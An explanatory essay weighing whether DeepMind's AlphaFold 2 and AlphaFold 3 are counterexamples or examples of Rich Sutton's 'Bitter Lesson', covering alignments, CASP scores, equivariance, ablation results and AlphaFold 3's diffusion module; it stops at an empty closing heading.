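# AlphaFold and Sutton's Bitter Lesson: from counterexample to example

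## What Sutton claimed, and what predicting a protein's structure involves

"The Bitter Lesson" is a short essay on the history of artificial intelligence by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by trial and error) and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. It argues that, in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. The essay's name is now also used for this thesis. AlphaFold is a series of programs from the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence.

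Both supporters and sceptics of Sutton's Bitter Lesson cite AlphaFold. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes AlphaFold 2 as a network whose design incorporates physical and biological knowledge about proteins, and sceptics present its success as a counterexample. AlphaFold 3, announced in 2024, dropped one prominent piece of that design, and supporters count it as a confirmation. Whether either side is right depends on what Sutton claimed and what kind of problem the two programs solve.

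### Sutton's argument

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), dated 13 March, starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Sutton observes that far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, yet most researchers work as if the computing power available to them were fixed. If it were, putting human knowledge into a program would be one of the few ways to improve it.

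He then describes a pattern he thinks AI researchers have repeated many times. They build what they know about the problem into a program, and it improves, which they find satisfying. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge begins to get in the way. Finally, a rival approach based on search and learning overtakes the first one. Search means trying very many possibilities, such as lines of play in chess, and learning means adjusting a program using data or games against itself. Sutton singles out these two because both can use as much computation as anyone can supply.

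Sutton gives four examples. In chess, a program using deep search beat the world champion in 1997. In Go, programs using search and self-play succeeded about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models replaced models of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and features.

Sutton gives three reasons why building in knowledge tends to get in the way. Researchers who spend time on one approach have less time for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. The third reason is technical: built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer make good use of extra computation. Sutton therefore doesn't call using knowledge and using computation incompatible. He writes that they "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to". This qualification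 matters for AlphaFold 2, which is a large trained network that also has expert knowledge built into it.

The essay closes by advising researchers to build in only the methods by which a program can discover things, and to leave out what people have already discovered. Sutton's examples of what to leave out include simple ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries. Yet a few paragraphs earlier he credits modern vision networks with using only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network that can detect an eye in the left corner can also detect one in the right. That is an assumption about space that people built in by hand. Sutton's advice therefore cannot be a ban on all built-in structure, but he gives no rule for how much is too much, and much of the disagreement about AlphaFold is over that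 question.

Sutton later qualified the lesson in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). He called it an empirical observation about seventy years of history, which need not hold for the next seventy. He also said that starting from human knowledge and then scaling up does not have to be bad, but in practice always has been. He was undecided about large language models because they use a lot of computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from their training text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

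On that stricter view, no version of AlphaFold is a clear example of the bitter lesson, since all of them learn from an archive that scientists compiled. But the archive holds measurements of nature rather than a record of what people think or say. And in 2019 Sutton counted speech recognisers trained on huge data sets as examples of his lesson, so learning from a fixed collection does not by itself disqualify a system.

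### What would count as a counterexample or an example

Sutton predicts that methods built on expert knowledge will win early, so an early victory for such a method cannot refute him. He expects a plainer method to start out less accurate and then overtake the knowledge-heavy one as computation grows. A counterexample would be a knowledge-heavy method that keeps or widens its lead as computation and data grow.

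An example supports Sutton only if a more general method wins *because* it uses more computation. A simpler successor may beat its predecessor because it had more training data, or because its engineers fixed other things at the same time. The part they removed may also have contributed little to the predecessor's performance. In these cases, the simplification would not be evidence that computation had replaced knowledge.

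Both tests are weakened by the phrase "in the long run", which sets no deadline. Sutton says Go followed chess by two decades, so a defender of the lesson can nearly always ask for more time. But his remark about the length of a research project suggests a wait of years rather than decades. AlphaFold 2 first competed in 2020, so it is fair to apply the tests now, though any result remains provisional.

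### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biochemists call each link in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. The input to a structure predictor is the protein's sequence, written as a string with one letter for each residue. The output is a set of positions in space. AlphaFold 2 gives three coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen.

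Laboratories can determine these positions by experiment, but a single structure may take months or years. Jumper and colleagues report that around 100,000 distinct proteins have known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. They write that before deep learning, researchers took two approaches to predicting structures. One was to simulate the physical forces that fold the chain, which proved very hard even for proteins of moderate size, partly because the simulations need so much computation and partly because nobody had an accurate enough model of the physics. The other was to infer the structure from the protein's evolutionary history, and it benefited from the growth of two collections of data.

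AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. According to PDBj's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone*, the archive dates from 1971, held 250,441 entries in March 2026, and received more than 20,000 new structures in 2025. It doubles in size every six to eight years, which is fast for experimental biology but slow compared with the fall in the price of computation. A research group with money can rent ten times as many processors next week, but it can't get ten times as many solved structures that way. Sutton's essay treats computation as a scarce resource that becomes plentiful. With proteins, experimental data may run short first, so expert knowledge could keep its value for longer.

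Sequences are far more plentiful. The same protein usually exists in many species, in versions that descend from a common ancestor. The sequences of these versions have diverged, but their folded shapes have changed much less. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) is a table of related sequences, with one protein in each row and matching positions in the same column.

The table contains structural information because residues that touch tend to change together. Suppose that positions 12 and 80 are far apart along the chain but side by side in the folded protein, and that their residues have opposite charges, so they attract. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 12 makes them repel and may damage the fold. A second mutation, at position 80, can repair the damage by reversing the charge there too. After long evolution, some species have a positive charge at 12 and a negative one at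 80, others have the reverse, and few have the same charge at both. Someone who sees only the table can notice that columns 12 and 80 vary together and guess that the two residues are neighbours. *Numerical Encodings of Amino Acids in Multivariate Gaussian Modeling* describes this hypothesis of compensating mutations in general form.

With enough guesses of this kind, modellers can work out a shape. Lesk (2020), in *Not Enough Natural Data?*, explains that the exact distances between all pairs of points determine a structure, except that they cannot distinguish it from its mirror image. An alignment gives only a rough indication that certain pairs are close, and modellers have to supply the rest from chemistry.

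The signal is also hard to extract. Researchers proposed the first method for finding such pairs in 1994, but the comparative studies cited in *Correlated Mutations* found that methods rarely got more than 20 per cent of contacts right. One source of error is indirect correlation. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may vary together without touching. In *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011) tried to separate true couplings from the noisy observed correlations.

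The alignment is hard to classify in the argument over the Bitter Lesson. Giving it to a program uses human knowledge, since biologists had to realise that evolution leaves this trace. But the alignment is also a large body of raw data, which a program can learn to interpret without being given the rules.

### CASP and its score

The standard test of structure predictors is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have determined, or are about to determine, but have not made public. The organisers release only the sequences. Teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental ones. For the 2026 round, CASP required that no paper, preprint, conference material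 or PDB entry reveal the experimental data before the modelling phase ended. This secrecy prevents a program from scoring well by reproducing an answer from its training data. The 2024 round, CASP16, drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions, according to its organisers (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

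The best-known score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. An assessor's program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far each residue lies from its true place, using one carbon atom in the backbone to mark the residue's position. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. CASP's *Results Table HELP* gives the formula for the usual version, GDT_TS:

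GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. A prediction with 40 per cent of its residues within 1 Å, 60 per cent within 2 Å, 80 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores (40 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 4 = 70. The percentages are cumulative, so a residue that is 0.5 Å off counts in all four, one that is 3 Å off counts in two, and one that is 9 Å off counts in none.

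For single proteins, this score now barely separates the best methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the median of the best scores passed 90 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 entered, rose slightly in 2022 and hardly moved in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out by then. They attribute the plateau mostly to errors in the experimental structures, which limit how closely any prediction can match them. This complicates the test for a counterexample, because a tie between two methods near the maximum achievable score is weak evidence about which one makes better use of computation. The comparison has to use harder structures, such as antibodies bound to their targets or RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Deep learning did no better than older methods on RNA in 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the PDB holds far fewer RNA structures to learn from.

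CASP (2026) shifted its seventeenth round towards these weak areas. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of the structures they produce. The team used both more computation and more biological information, so the result does not favour either side of the dispute.

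### Inductive bias, equivariance and invariance

An inductive bias is any assumption built into a model or its training that favours some solutions before the model sees data. Every learning system has some, because a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16 (doubling) or 14 (adding 2, then 4, then 6). The debate about AlphaFold is therefore over how many assumptions to build in and how specific to proteins they should be.

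One assumption comes up constantly: the laws of physics do not depend on which way a protein is facing. Turn a protein around and every atom moves, but it is still the same protein. A designer can build this fact into a network as equivariance, the property that rotating or shifting the input rotates or shifts the output in the same way. In symbols, a function f is equivariant if

f(Rx + t) = Rf(x) + t

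where x stands for the positions of the atoms, R for a rotation and t for a shift. Invariance is the property that the output does not change at all: f(Rx + t) = f(x).

Two atoms on a flat sheet illustrate the difference between invariance and equivariance. One is at (1, 0) and the other at (4, 4). A quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin sends any point (a, b) to (−b, a), so the atoms move to (0, 1) and (−4, 4). The distance between them is 5 both before and after the rotation, so distance is invariant. The point halfway between them moves from (2.5, 2) to (−2, 2.5). Rotating the original midpoint gives the same result, so the midpoint is equivariant.

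Orientation matters in AlphaFold 2 even though its input, a sequence of letters, has none. The program drafts a structure and then revises it several times, and each revision takes positions as input and outputs new ones. Jumper and colleagues designed the revision step so that rotating the draft rotates the revised structure in the same way. The alternative is to leave this property out of the network's design and train the network on copies of each structure in many random orientations until it handles them all about equally well. That takes more computation but requires the designer to build in less geometry.

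## AlphaFold 2 as a case against the lesson

John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for its work, says he doesn't love the Bitter Lesson "as people try and apply it" and calls AlphaFold 2 "the opposite of that". He said this in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), an interview he gave before moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. He explains that his team did so much specialised design because it had limited data, and that language models now face the same limit because the internet is finite too.

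He argues against the conclusion that researchers should stop working on architecture, meaning a network's parts and how they connect, but he doesn't think more built-in knowledge is always better. He advises designers to be humble about which facts they write into the code and which they leave the network to learn. He estimates that even a very successful researcher's ideas fail nine times out of ten.

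Others had made parts of this argument before him. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper before publication, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* in July 2021 that he had expected DeepMind to use its enormous computing resources to get past problems that other groups would have to solve by cleverness, but found almost the opposite. The training figures support him. Jumper and colleagues trained the network on 128 of Google's TPU v3 cores for about eleven days. For the 2020 contest, they also used eight times the usual computation on each prediction, averaging over different samples of the alignment, and later found that this made almost no difference to accuracy.

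Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of relying on scale, told Communications of the ACM after the Nobel award that AlphaFold is "a neurosymbolic system", one that combines neural networks with explicit rules. Neither he nor AlQuraishi names Sutton, but Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, addresses the lesson directly. He argues that Deep Blue, the program in Sutton's chess example, owed its success to expert knowledge as well as search. He also quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who credits progress in protein folding to domain knowledge combined with machine learning.

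Marcus's label fits AlphaFold 2 only loosely. Conventional programs search databases for related sequences before the network runs, and a physics program adjusts the bonds afterwards without making the prediction more accurate. A trained network produces the structure, so the case against the lesson depends on how much knowledge about proteins the designers put into that network.

### From a borrowed network to a purpose-built one

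AlphaFold 1, which won the 2018 round of CASP, worked in two stages. *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes a convolutional network that used statistics from the alignment to predict the angles of the chain and the distance between every pair of residues. A separate program then adjusted a model of the chain in many small steps to fit those predictions as closely as possible.

Jumper says the network was an off-the-shelf design from computer vision, with the protein-specific parts wrapped around it. He sees no reason why a design suited to images should also suit proteins. Convolution combines only neighbouring cells of a table, and residues that touch may be far apart in the chain. At one point in AlphaFold 2's development, the network contained both convolutional layers and attention layers. Attention lets each item take in information from many others, with learned weights that set how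 much comes from each. When a team member deleted the convolutional layers without replacing them, the network became more accurate.

The two-stage arrangement also caused problems. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi points out that a network that predicts all the distances at once can produce a set that no arrangement of points in space satisfies. The second stage then has to find a structure that fits them approximately, and the network never learns from the errors in that structure. A system trained end to end avoids this, because the error in the final coordinates is used to adjust every part of it.

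The slides for Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, show that the new approach did not improve on AlphaFold 1 at first. After AlphaFold 1, the team worked for a while without evolutionary information to learn how to build physics into a network. In October 2018, the team fed AlphaFold 1's predicted distances into an early version of the new structure module, which scored about 2 GDT points below AlphaFold 1. The team then redesigned the part of the network that reads the alignment, using attention that alternates between its rows and columns. According to the slides, this worked better almost immediately because the network's operations now matched the scientific problem.

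### The Evoformer and its triangles

AlphaFold 2's central network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks, each of which updates two tables. One table represents the alignment, and the other has a cell for every pair of residues. Each cell holds a list of numbers that describe how the two residues relate, and the network learns in training what those numbers should mean.

To pass information from the alignment to the pair table, a block multiplies the features of two columns together within each sequence and combines the products across all the sequences. This lets the network learn to detect columns that vary together, such as 12 and 80. In the other direction, the pair table influences the attention within the alignment, so that positions that seem related exchange more information. AlphaFold 1 instead received a summary of the alignment once, at the start.

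The pair table also has to be consistent with itself. If residues i and j are 4 Å apart, and j and k are 5 Å apart, then i and k can be at most 9 Å apart. The designers did not write this rule into the network. They gave it triangle updates, which revise the cell for i and k by using the cells that link each of them to a third residue j. One kind of triangle update, in simplified form, is

update(i, k) = Σⱼ a(i, j) × b(k, j)

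where a and b are learned transformations of the cells and the sum runs over every residue j. The other kind uses attention. Jumper and colleagues found that a network with either kind alone predicts structures accurately, and that the combination does better.

AlQuraishi regards this as a general principle for using expert knowledge. Many groups, including his own, had tried to enforce the triangle rule mathematically. AlphaFold 2 only lets the three relevant cells exchange information easily, and training determines what the network does with it.

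### From the pair table to a structure

The structure module turns the pair table into positions in space. It treats each residue's backbone as a rigid body with its own position and orientation, and starts with all of them at a single point. The designers knew that chemical bonds join the residues in a chain, but they let the module break it. AlphaFold 1 had kept the chain intact. Jumper compares folding an intact chain to steering a robot arm with 900 joints, where turning one joint swings everything beyond it. Because the residues can move independently in AlphaFold 2, the module can correct all parts of the protein at the same time, and eight rounds are enough.

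In each round, the residues exchange information through invariant point attention (IPA). The score that governs how much residue i takes from residue j is roughly

score(i, j) = m(i, j) + p(i, j) − c Σ |Tᵢqᵢ − Tⱼkⱼ|²

Here m measures how well the learned features of the two residues match, p comes from the pair table, and c is a learned positive weight. The network generates the points qᵢ and kⱼ in each residue's own coordinates, and Tᵢ is the rotation and shift that put residue i in its place. The sum runs over several such points. Rotating the whole protein applies the same rotation to every T, so the distances between the points stay the same and the score is invariant. The module then moves each residue by an amount expressed in that residue's own coordinates, which makes the whole step equivariant.

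Training requires a measure of error, and Jumper thinks the one his team devised, the frame-aligned point error (FAPE), probably mattered more than IPA. It places the predicted structure over the true one so that a single residue matches in position and orientation, then measures how far every atom is from its true place. It repeats this for each residue and averages the results, with a cap on large errors:

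FAPE = average over k and i of min(|Tₖ⁻¹xᵢ − T̂ₖ⁻¹x̂ᵢ|, cap)

where x stands for the atom positions, k for the residue used for the alignment, and the hats mark the true structure. Unlike distances alone, FAPE can tell a protein from its mirror image, because a mirrored structure looks different from a residue's own coordinates.

Finally, AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back into the start of the network and runs it again, up to three more times. The team calls this recycling. With four passes through 48 blocks, a protein goes through 192 blocks. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show what the network would predict after each block. For some proteins, the structure was nearly right within the first few blocks, while a small, difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 needed almost all 192.

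In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's backbones had a median error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. AlQuraishi reports a median GDT of 92.4, a level he had not expected most predictions to reach until the late 2020s.

### A hundredth of the structures

Jumper's main evidence that AlphaFold 2 improved on AlphaFold 1 because of its design comes from comparing their training data. He says both systems learned from the same structures, so the improvement cannot come from extra data. He also cites a study in which AlphaFold 2, trained on 1 per cent of the PDB, beat AlphaFold 1, and he concludes that his team's ideas were worth a hundredfold increase in data. However, the figures he gives from memory, about 15,000 of 150,000 structures, amount to 10 per cent, not 1 per cent.

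The study itself supports the smaller share. In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, including AlQuraishi, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as open software that other groups can train. They trained it on random subsets of the protein chains and scored it by lDDT, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. With 1,000 chains (0.76 per cent of the full set), the model reached 0.64. AlphaFold 1, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest. With 10,000 chains (7.6 per cent), OpenFold passed 0.81, close to the 0.83 it reached with the full set.

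The smallest subset's lead of 0.02 is uncertain because the two scores come from different tests. Ahdritz and colleagues tested their model on proteins from CAMEO, a service that continuously evaluates predictors on new structures, while AlphaFold 1 was tested at CASP, whose organisers look for difficult targets. The 10,000-chain model's lead is too large to dismiss for this reason. But even the smallest subset came with alignments drawn from huge sequence databases, some of them newer than those available in 2018. The model needed far fewer structures than AlphaFold 1, but the total biological data it used was not a hundred times smaller.

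Variety in the training data also mattered. A model trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random.

These results make AlphaFold 2 a strong example of design making up for scarce data, but they don't show which part of the design was responsible. AlphaFold 2 differs from AlphaFold 1 in its triangle updates and rigid residues, which build in knowledge of proteins, but also in its attention and end-to-end training, which researchers apply to many kinds of problems.

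### How much equivariance contributed

In the popular version of the case, AlphaFold 2 succeeded because of equivariance. Many researchers were working on equivariant networks when the paper appeared, and Jumper recalls that they took AlphaFold 2 as a great victory for the idea. He had expected the paper's ablations to dispel that view. AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 GDT points higher than AlphaFold 1. By his account, removing IPA lowered the score by 2 or 2.5 of those points, and removing both IPA and recycling lowered it by perhaps 12 to 15, the largest loss in any of the experiments.

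The paper's ablation chart is consistent with his account, although it plots the losses as points without giving their values. Removing IPA causes one of the smaller losses, and removing both IPA and recycling causes the largest. AlQuraishi, who read the chart as a reviewer, called it shocking that removing IPA had so little effect.

| Change to AlphaFold 2 | Approximate loss in GDT points | Source |
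|---|---|---|
| Pairwise statistics in place of the raw alignment | 1 to 2 | Jumper, on Machine Learning Street Talk |
| No IPA | 2 to 2.5 | Jumper, on Machine Learning Street Talk |
| Two large sequence databases left out when making predictions | 6.1 | Jumper and colleagues |
| No IPA and no recycling | 12 to 15 | Jumper, on Machine Learning Street Talk |

The small drop in accuracy from removing IPA does not quite measure the value of equivariance, because the experiment removed all of the network's attention in three dimensions, not only the symmetry of that attention. The experiment also kept FAPE, which is itself invariant because rotating the whole prediction also rotates each residue's own coordinates, leaving the error unchanged. So even without IPA, the network never had to learn the orientation in which a protein was stored in the archive.

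Removing recycling alone reduced accuracy more than removing IPA alone, but much less than removing both. Evidently their functions overlap. Each lets the network refine a draft structure, so either can largely compensate for the loss of the other. Jumper says his team solved most problems in two ways because that worked better than solving them in one.

This overlap partly supports Sutton's view. Recycling contains no special knowledge of geometry and only runs the network again, so extra computation largely replaced a component that experts had designed by hand. The replacement takes a lot of computation, though. AlQuraishi notes that recycling repeats a network of 48 blocks up to three times, while IPA consists of eight rounds of one small module, and he considers IPA far more efficient for the late stages of refinement.

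So neither equivariance nor any other component won the contest by itself. Even the largest accuracy loss in the ablations was only about half of the gap to AlphaFold 1, and Jumper wrote on one of his Nobel slides that "all of it" mattered. DeepMind later dropped IPA from AlphaFold 3.

### What the network had to learn for itself

Some readers count AlphaFold 2 as an example of the lesson. Nottingham does so in *the bitter lesson six years on* because AlphaFold 2 replaced hand-crafted energy functions, the formulas that earlier programs used to judge how plausible a structure was. There is considerable evidence for this view. AlphaFold 2 learns from the raw alignment and learns to build the structure itself, whereas its predecessor relied on statistics that people had chosen and a separate optimiser. When the team stopped the error in the final structure from training the rest of the network,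 accuracy fell more than when they removed IPA, and the drop was among the largest from any single change.

AlphaFold 2 also produced much of its own training data. Jumper and colleagues used a first version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and measured structures. Three quarters of the training examples came from the predictions. This technique, called distillation, uses computation to make sequences useful for training even when nobody has measured their structures.

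The designers also left out some well-known chemistry. The bond between one residue and the next is about 1.3 Å long, and Jumper says the team did not give the network this number because the data would make it obvious. That is true of the main stage of training, but the team added a penalty for impossible bonds in the later fine-tuning stage, and the physics program that runs after the network enforces the correct geometry exactly. The network also forms hydrogen bonds, which hold much of a protein's shape together, without any formula for scoring them.

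Jumper replies that learning from data still leaves the designer much to decide. He says the most important changes his team made to the architecture concerned which units of the network communicated and how. The team had to know that three distances constrain one another before arranging the pair table in triangles, and that a residue's backbone is rigid before treating it as one body. The ablation chart supports him. Accuracy fell more when the team replaced the triangle updates and some related connections with ordinary attention along rows and columns than when it removed IPA.

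Both sides can therefore point to large effects in the same set of experiments, and their disagreement depends on what counts as built-in knowledge. AlphaFold 2 contains less of it than AlphaFold 1 did if the term means rules about what the answer must look like, but much more if it includes decisions about which pieces of information the network should combine. Sutton's essay does not settle which meaning to use, because his approval of convolution fits the first and his advice about space fits the second.

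On the second meaning, AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that expert design can help a great deal when data are scarce. But Sutton expects such designs to win early, and none of these experiments tests his prediction that general methods will overtake them as computation grows. The network without triangles had a plainer design, but the team did not give it extra computation to compensate. Ahdritz and colleagues varied the amount of data and kept the design fixed. Neither study trained a general-purpose network on the same structures with far more computation.

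## AlphaFold 3 as a case for the lesson

AlphaFold 3 comes closer to testing Sutton's prediction, because Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs replaced a highly specialised part of AlphaFold 2 with a more general one. Chaitanya Joshi, who studies neural networks for molecules, wrote the blog post *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?* after Jumper's Nobel lecture. In it, he calls AlphaFold 3 a very effective demonstration of geometric symmetries "learnt at scale". He adds that built-in equivariance can limit what a network can represent. In a footnote, he remarks that this echoes the Bitter Lesson, but concedes that Jumper's lecture is all about building in the right inductive biases.

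Joshi's explanation is about hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most networks, are fastest at multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. Transformers, the attention-based networks behind large language models, consist mostly of such multiplications. The best equivariant networks can be orders of magnitude slower to train, so a transformer can make many more passes through the data in the same time. Joshi limits this argument to programs that generate structures, and expects built-in symmetry to remain useful for simulating how molecules move, where exact symmetry matters and data can be scarce.

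Other researchers describe the same change but don't quite present AlphaFold 3 as proof of the lesson. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) calls AlphaFold 3 the most notable example of a shift from built-in equivariance to training on rotated data. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, mentions AlphaFold 3 shortly before discussing Sutton, but its two examples of the lesson are end-to-end learning and large language models. It describes the evidence on rotation as conflicting. In *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023) suggested that their program for predicting the shapes of small molecules might be an example of the Bitter Lesson for that task. AlphaFold 3's developers cite this work as a precedent for leaving equivariance out.

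### Building a structure out of noise

AlphaFold 2's structure module moves residues as rigid bodies. A drug or a metal ion has no protein backbone, so the module would have needed special rules for each new kind of molecule. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, give this as one reason for replacing the module. Their other reason is that removing most of its complexity had reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only slightly.

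The replacement, the diffusion module, treats every atom as a point with three coordinates. In training, the program takes a known structure x and displaces all its atoms at random:

noisy structure = x + σε

where ε is a set of random numbers and σ sets how large the displacements are. The network receives the noisy structure, the noise level σ and the output of the trunk, the large network that runs before the diffusion module. It has to predict x. When σ is small, the atoms are almost in place and the network learns local chemistry, such as the lengths of bonds. When σ is large, it has to learn the overall arrangement.

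To predict a new structure, the program starts from random positions and lowers the noise level step by step. In simplified form, each step is

new position = guess + (σₙₑₓₜ / σ) × (old position − guess)

where the guess is the network's current prediction for that atom. If an atom lies 10 Å from the guess and the noise level falls from 5 to 4, the atom ends the step 8 Å away. The network then makes a new guess from the updated positions. The program also adds some fresh noise along the way, which lets it explore alternatives.

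Diffusion made some hand-written chemistry unnecessary. A network that must output one structure tends to average the possibilities when several are plausible, and the average of two good structures may contain impossible bonds. A diffusion model produces a range of structures, each with sharply defined local detail, so Abramson and colleagues could drop AlphaFold 2's carefully tuned penalties for impossible geometry. Some chemistry remains in the training, however. The later stages include an error term for bonds, according to *The Illustrated AlphaFold*, a guide by Elana Simon and Jake Silberg.

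### Learning symmetry from rotated copies

The diffusion module's design does not guarantee that it will treat a protein and a rotated copy of it the same way. The team trained it to do so by randomly rotating and shifting the training structures. The trunk processes each training example once, and the diffusion module then trains on 48 copies of the structure, each with its own rotation, shift and noise. This is practical because the diffusion module needs much less computation than the trunk. In the first stage of training, each step used 256 examples and therefore 12,288 noisy structures.

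Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's architecture did not require invariance or equivariance, so they left both out to make it simpler. They do not say that this made predictions more accurate.

Training on rotated copies is the part of AlphaFold 3 that best fits Sutton's argument, because it uses computation to handle something AlphaFold 2's designers had worked out by hand. But people still supplied the knowledge that orientation doesn't matter, an inductive bias they put into the training data instead of the network. One of the error measures used in training also compares distances between atoms, which rotation doesn't change.

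The network itself still has a different, exact symmetry. Shuffling the list of residues or atoms does not change the prediction, provided that each keeps the labels that show where it belongs. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that this is probably AlphaFold's big symmetry, and that rotating the whole structure is a much weaker one. A weak symmetry should be fairly easy to learn from examples, though perhaps not for every task. *Improving Molecular Modeling with Geometric GNNs* (2024) reports a test prompted by AlphaFold 3. On another molecular problem, a plain network could not match a version with the symmetry imposed, even with many extra layers.

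### What the redesign removed and what it kept

Equivariance applied only to the last part of AlphaFold 2. Jumper attributes more than 90 per cent of that system's computation and accuracy to its trunk, the Evoformer, so the trunk matters more in judging how general AlphaFold 3 is. The table draws on Abramson and colleagues, *The Illustrated AlphaFold* and *Architectural highlights of AlphaFold3*, a summary from an Oxford research group.

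| Part of AlphaFold 2 | In AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|
| Invariant point attention and rigid residues | Removed |
| Penalties for impossible geometry | Mostly removed |
| Side task of guessing hidden letters in the alignment | Removed |
| Processing of the alignment | Cut from 48 blocks to 4, with cheaper operations |
| The alignment as an input | Kept |
| Pair table with triangle updates | Kept, in 48 blocks |
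| Templates (known structures of similar proteins) | Kept |
| Recycling | Kept |
| Distillation | Kept, with AlphaFold 2's predictions added |

AlphaFold 3 no longer trains by guessing hidden letters in protein sequences, which doesn't fit the popular story that it followed Sutton's lesson. This is a general learning method, close to the one that produces language models, and it needs no measured structures. Sutton would arguably have liked it as much as any part of AlphaFold 2. Simon and Silberg could find no explanation from the team for dropping it. They also note that some other protein models were becoming much simpler at the time, while "AlphaFold remains this complicated!"

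Most of AlphaFold 3's diffusion module can fairly be called generic, and Abramson and colleagues describe it as a relatively standard approach. However, the module uses the pair table to guide attention between atoms, which Simon and Silberg had not seen in other fields. The system as a whole is not generic, since it still searches databases for related sequences and arranges its main computation around triangles of residues.

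That arrangement takes a lot of computation. The triangle updates cover every combination of three residues, so doubling the length of a protein multiplies this work by eight. *MegaFold*, which presents the Supercomputing System AI Lab's system for training AlphaFold 3 faster, compares AlphaFold 3 with a language model of similar size. AlphaFold 3 took about ten times as long per training step, and a single GPU could train it on only about 380 tokens at a time. A token here is one residue, one unit of DNA or RNA, or one atom of another molecule. The paper attributes this to the database searches and to many operations that need a lot of computation and memory.

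Sutton warned that built-in knowledge can make a method hard to scale, and AlphaFold 3 still has this problem. Joshi's argument about hardware applies well to the diffusion module, but most of the computation happens in other parts of the model.

### More breadth than accuracy

Abramson and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3, a version of AlphaFold 2 adapted to predict several proteins together. AlphaFold 3 was better at predicting single proteins, the task AlphaFold 2 was built for (P = 1.7 × 10⁻³⁴). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a low P value doesn't mean it is large. The plateau in CASP scores for single proteins suggests a small gain, although errors in the experimental structures may hide some of it.

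The gain in scope is much clearer. AlphaFold 2 accepted only proteins, while AlphaFold 3 accepts nearly every kind of molecule in the PDB. Abramson and colleagues tested it on PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures of small molecules bound to proteins, and counted a prediction as correct if the small molecule's atoms were typically within 2 Å of their true positions. AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, a conventional program for this task, even though Vina was given information from the solved structure about where the molecule binds. It also beat a specialised neural network at predicting the structures of proteins bound to DNA or RNA. On ten RNA structures from the 2022 round of CASP, it did better than the best AI entry but not as well as the best team that used human expertise.

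Diffusion helped mainly by making this breadth manageable. In *How we built AlphaFold 3*, an article for Google, Gartenberg (2024) writes that it "greatly simplified" handling the new molecules. In the same article, Lindsay Willmore, an engineer on the project, says the team's approach was to train on everything in the data set and see how far they could get.

AlphaFold 3 outperformed Vina, which relies on formulas for how molecules attract and repel each other, much as statistical models once displaced hand-built models of speech. This is good evidence for learning over hand-written rules. But AlphaFold 2, which had equivariance built in, had already outperformed such rules on single proteins. The result is therefore little evidence of whether AlphaFold 3 succeeded because of its plainer structure module.

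### Whether computation made the difference

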